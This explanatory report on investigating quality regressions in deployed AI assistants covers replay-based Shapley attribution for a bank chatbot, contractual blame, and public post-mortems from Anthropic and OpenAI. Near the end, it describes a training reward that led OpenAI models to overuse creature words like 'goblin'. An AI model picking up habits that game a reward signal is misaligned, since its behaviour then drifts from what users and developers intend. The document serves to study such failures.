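All of these rows are correct. Restoring either copy of the number would repair the assistant, neither deletion would have done harm alone, and the fall came after the second deletion. The equal Shapley split is a convention for dividing a joint effect. Someone who thinks the bank should have read the log before deleting the last copy will find the split too generous to the bank. In such a case, the report should include the full table of replay results so that readers can see how much the attribution depends on the method. OpenAI's early explanation of the GPT-4o update suggests that strong interactions between changes occur in practice.

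### One customer's complaint

Shapley shares describe a group of conversations. P accounts for 61 percent of the fall in the bank example, but this does not mean there is a 61 percent chance that P kept a particular customer from getting an offer.

Suppose a customer wrote on 10 March and the system gave her a distress score of 0.7. She would have gone to an adviser under the old threshold, but did not under the new one. T made the difference in her case, although it accounts for little more than a quarter of the overall fall. Another customer with a score of 0.3 would not have reached either threshold, so T is irrelevant to his complaint. To answer an individual complaint, staff need the customer's configuration identifier and recorded score. They should also replay the conversation many times under each configuration, because a single reply could differ by chance.

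### Authority, breach and blame

Only now should the investigators look at the authority fields. They find a different pattern from the one in the replay.

| Change | Share of the fall | Authority | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12.8 points | The bank's product manager approved it as a way to shorten answers | Disputed |
| T | 5.8 points | The bank's risk committee approved it | None |
| M | 2.3 points, within the noise | The provider could release new snapshots but had to give 14 days' notice | Yes, of the notice clause |

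The provider committed the only clear breach, by giving late notice of its new snapshot, but that change had no measurable effect. The bank would struggle to show that the late notice caused it any loss, though it may be tempted to blame the provider because a missed deadline is easy to prove and the other two changes involve its own staff. The late notice did make the investigation harder, because with 14 days' warning the bank could have tested the snapshot before adopting it and introduced it separately from the other two changes.

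P was the largest cause, and whether anyone authorised its effect is debatable. The integrator can argue that the manager approved the exact words, and that "resolve in chat where possible" would ordinarily be read as discouraging referrals. The bank can reply that the manager approved a way to shorten answers, and that the integrator predicted no change in offers of an adviser and tested only the length of replies. Both arguments are partly right. The manager authorised the text but had no warning of the effect, and the integrator had a duty to check for that effect if the contract required specific approval for wording on referrals. The integrator seems to bear most of the practical blame for P because it wrote the sentence and made the wrong prediction, but a manager who read the sentence carefully could have stopped it.

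T was fully authorised, and it was the one change certain to reduce handovers, because it raised the threshold for them. If the committee raised the threshold because the most distressed customers were waiting too long for an adviser, the decision may have been right even though other customers lost help. If the committee only wanted to save money, customers have good reason to object. No contract was broken in either case. The entry should include the committee's reason, but someone has to judge whether it was good enough.

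The same separation applies to any conclusion drawn from records. As Zhao notes, finding that an action violated a stated policy does not by itself decide liability. It also does not establish what a person intended. The customers need not wait for the companies to agree, since the bank, like Air Canada, would probably have to answer to them first.

### Retired snapshots and other limits of replay

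If the provider has withdrawn the old snapshot, the integrator can replay only the four combinations that include M. These give 60 percent with M alone, 46 with M and P, 54 with M and T, and 41 with all three. That is enough to divide the 19-point drop from 60 to 41 between P and T. P lowers the result by 14 points without T and 13 with it, while T lowers it by 6 points without P and 5 with it. Averaging these effects gives P a share of 13.5 points and T a share of 5.5, which still supports the conclusion that P was the main cause.

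The estimate for M is weaker because the integrator would have to compare the live rate of 62 percent in February with a replayed rate of 60, and any difference between the replay and the live service would count as an effect of M. If M had been the most likely cause, losing the old snapshot would have ruined the investigation. A later run on whatever model now has the same name is no substitute, since the provider may have changed it again. *NovaFabric* calls such a run "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

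Even with both snapshots, replay measures M only as a whole. A provider's update can include new weights, new safety rules and changes to its servers. Chishti and colleagues point out that a deployer cannot tell these apart, or separate them from ordinary randomness, unless the provider discloses more.

Replaying a conversation is also difficult because users react to what the assistant writes. A customer who isn't offered an adviser may ask for one, argue or leave. The stored messages after the first reply were responses to the original wording, so they may make no sense after a different reply. The bank therefore stops the replay after one reply and bases its rate on that reply alone. This leaves out some of what matters to customers, such as whether the assistant agreed when they asked for a person.

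Software can simulate the customer's side of a conversation, with mixed results. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* tried simulating participants' complete conversations, found that the results differed from human ones, and went back to replaying single messages. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) includes a useful safeguard. It replays a programmer's recorded session with three different agents and a simulated version of the programmer, then shows the replays to the real programmer, who ranks the agents. A bank could similarly ask a few of the customers who complained whether the simulated customer behaves as they would have. But people may not know how they would have reacted, and asking someone to relive a debt crisis for a test may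 be unkind.

### Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem

Anthropic's investigation of August and September 2025 is the most detailed public account of several overlapping faults. In early August, users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August.

Anthropic's explanation changed as the company learned more. Willison quotes an early notice that attributed the problem to one rollout of the software that runs the models. According to the notice, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident page for the wider investigation, added Opus 3 to the affected models as late as 12 September. Anthropic's post-mortem of 17 September describes three separate faults.

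| Fault | Began | Where it appeared | Basis for the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for longer inputs | 5 August | Mainly Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service; at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock | Shares of misrouted traffic |
| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's API only | A distinctive symptom, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers |
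| New code exposed a compiler fault in the choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's API only | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5; compatible user reports for Opus 3; never reproduced on Sonnet 4 |

The third fault has two dates because the post-mortem gives the release date of the new code as 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. The difference matters because the second fault also began on 25 August. If both changes went out together, we cannot use the dates to separate their effects on a model that had both.

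Knowing where each fault occurred was more useful to Anthropic than knowing the dates. The second and third faults did not reach other companies' platforms, so a customer who used Claude only through Bedrock could rule out both. The stray characters also pointed to a particular kind of error, which a vague complaint that Claude seemed less intelligent would not have done.

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the routine server change that worsened the misrouting, but nobody at Anthropic immediately connected the two. Anthropic says it lacked a clear way to link the reports to each of its recent changes. A single list of all changes, newest first, would have shown the server change at the top.

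Replay had limited success. The compiler fault depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, so an engineer could make it disappear by trying to observe it. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. These rules protect people and should stay, so a company needs to give users a simple way to submit a conversation for investigation.

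Anthropic reversed the third change on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the fault there. This was a reasonable precaution, but it adds little evidence about the cause. The company had corrected the second fault on 2 September and released a repair for the first on 4 September, so if Sonnet 4's answers then improved, nobody could tell from the dates which repair was responsible. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much each fault contributed.

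### The 2026 successor

The three faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 led to a second post-mortem. According to Anthropic's account, the company began investigating in early March, but neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first.

Part of the reason was that not all staff used the version customers had. The bug that repeatedly discarded Claude's earlier reasoning was especially hard to find because Anthropic was running an unrelated internal experiment with message queues and had separately changed how the program displays reasoning. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so testers missed it even when they tried the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Two changes can therefore interact to hide a fault as well as to create one, and investigators may wrongly rule out the real cause if their test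 configuration differs from the complainant's in a seemingly harmless way.

The same bug also led some users to report that they were reaching their usage limits sooner, which looked like an unrelated problem. A log-keeper who treated the two complaints as separate would have looked for two causes. Anthropic believes users reached their limits sooner because discarding the reasoning also stopped the system from reusing stored input, so each request used more of the user's limit.

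The line-by-line test that found the damaging length limit used the removal method from the bank example. It identified which line to delete, which was the urgent need. But Anthropic also says that the instruction did its harm in combination with other prompt changes. The published 3 percent drop is therefore the effect of that line given the rest of the prompt, and the account does not include the line's effect on its own.

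According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first, and that its depth of reasoning had declined. InfoQ notes that the post-mortem does not verify all her claims. As an outsider, she could detect a shift in behaviour from her records, but only Anthropic had the list of changes needed to explain it. Users with good conversation logs can complete the first two steps of the procedure but have to ask the provider for the third.

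### Complaints without a single cause

Some investigations find no main cause. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had become worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one. The tests ruled out two months of prompt changes and the web search feature as causes. The team also found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model and concluded that they made no difference.

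The team found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex summarised long conversations to save space, and a growing share of sessions relied on this, but repeated summarising reduced its accuracy. A bug in token selection made some answers switch language mid-sentence, though it affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Part of the change also came from users, who had begun to connect more tools. The team found no single large issue that would explain a consistent decline.

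The team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) to narrow the search. Sixty switches allow more than 10¹⁸ configurations, so having fewer may help future investigations more than any improvement in replay. For a complaint like this, the log should list the small causes with their estimated effects and leave the rest unexplained.

A cause can also outlast the change that introduced it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later divided its traffic by the personality users had selected and found that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic.

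A third of the creature mentions came from responses that did not use the Nerdy system prompt, so the prompt alone could not explain them. OpenAI examined its training and found that, in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to replies with creature words. The habit grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. Later training could reinforce it because OpenAI reused some of the models' replies as training examples.

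OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but mentions of goblins increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. An investigator who listed only the changes in force would have wrongly excluded Nerdy. The list in the third step must therefore include earlier changes that could have influenced the current model's training, and only the provider can identify them.
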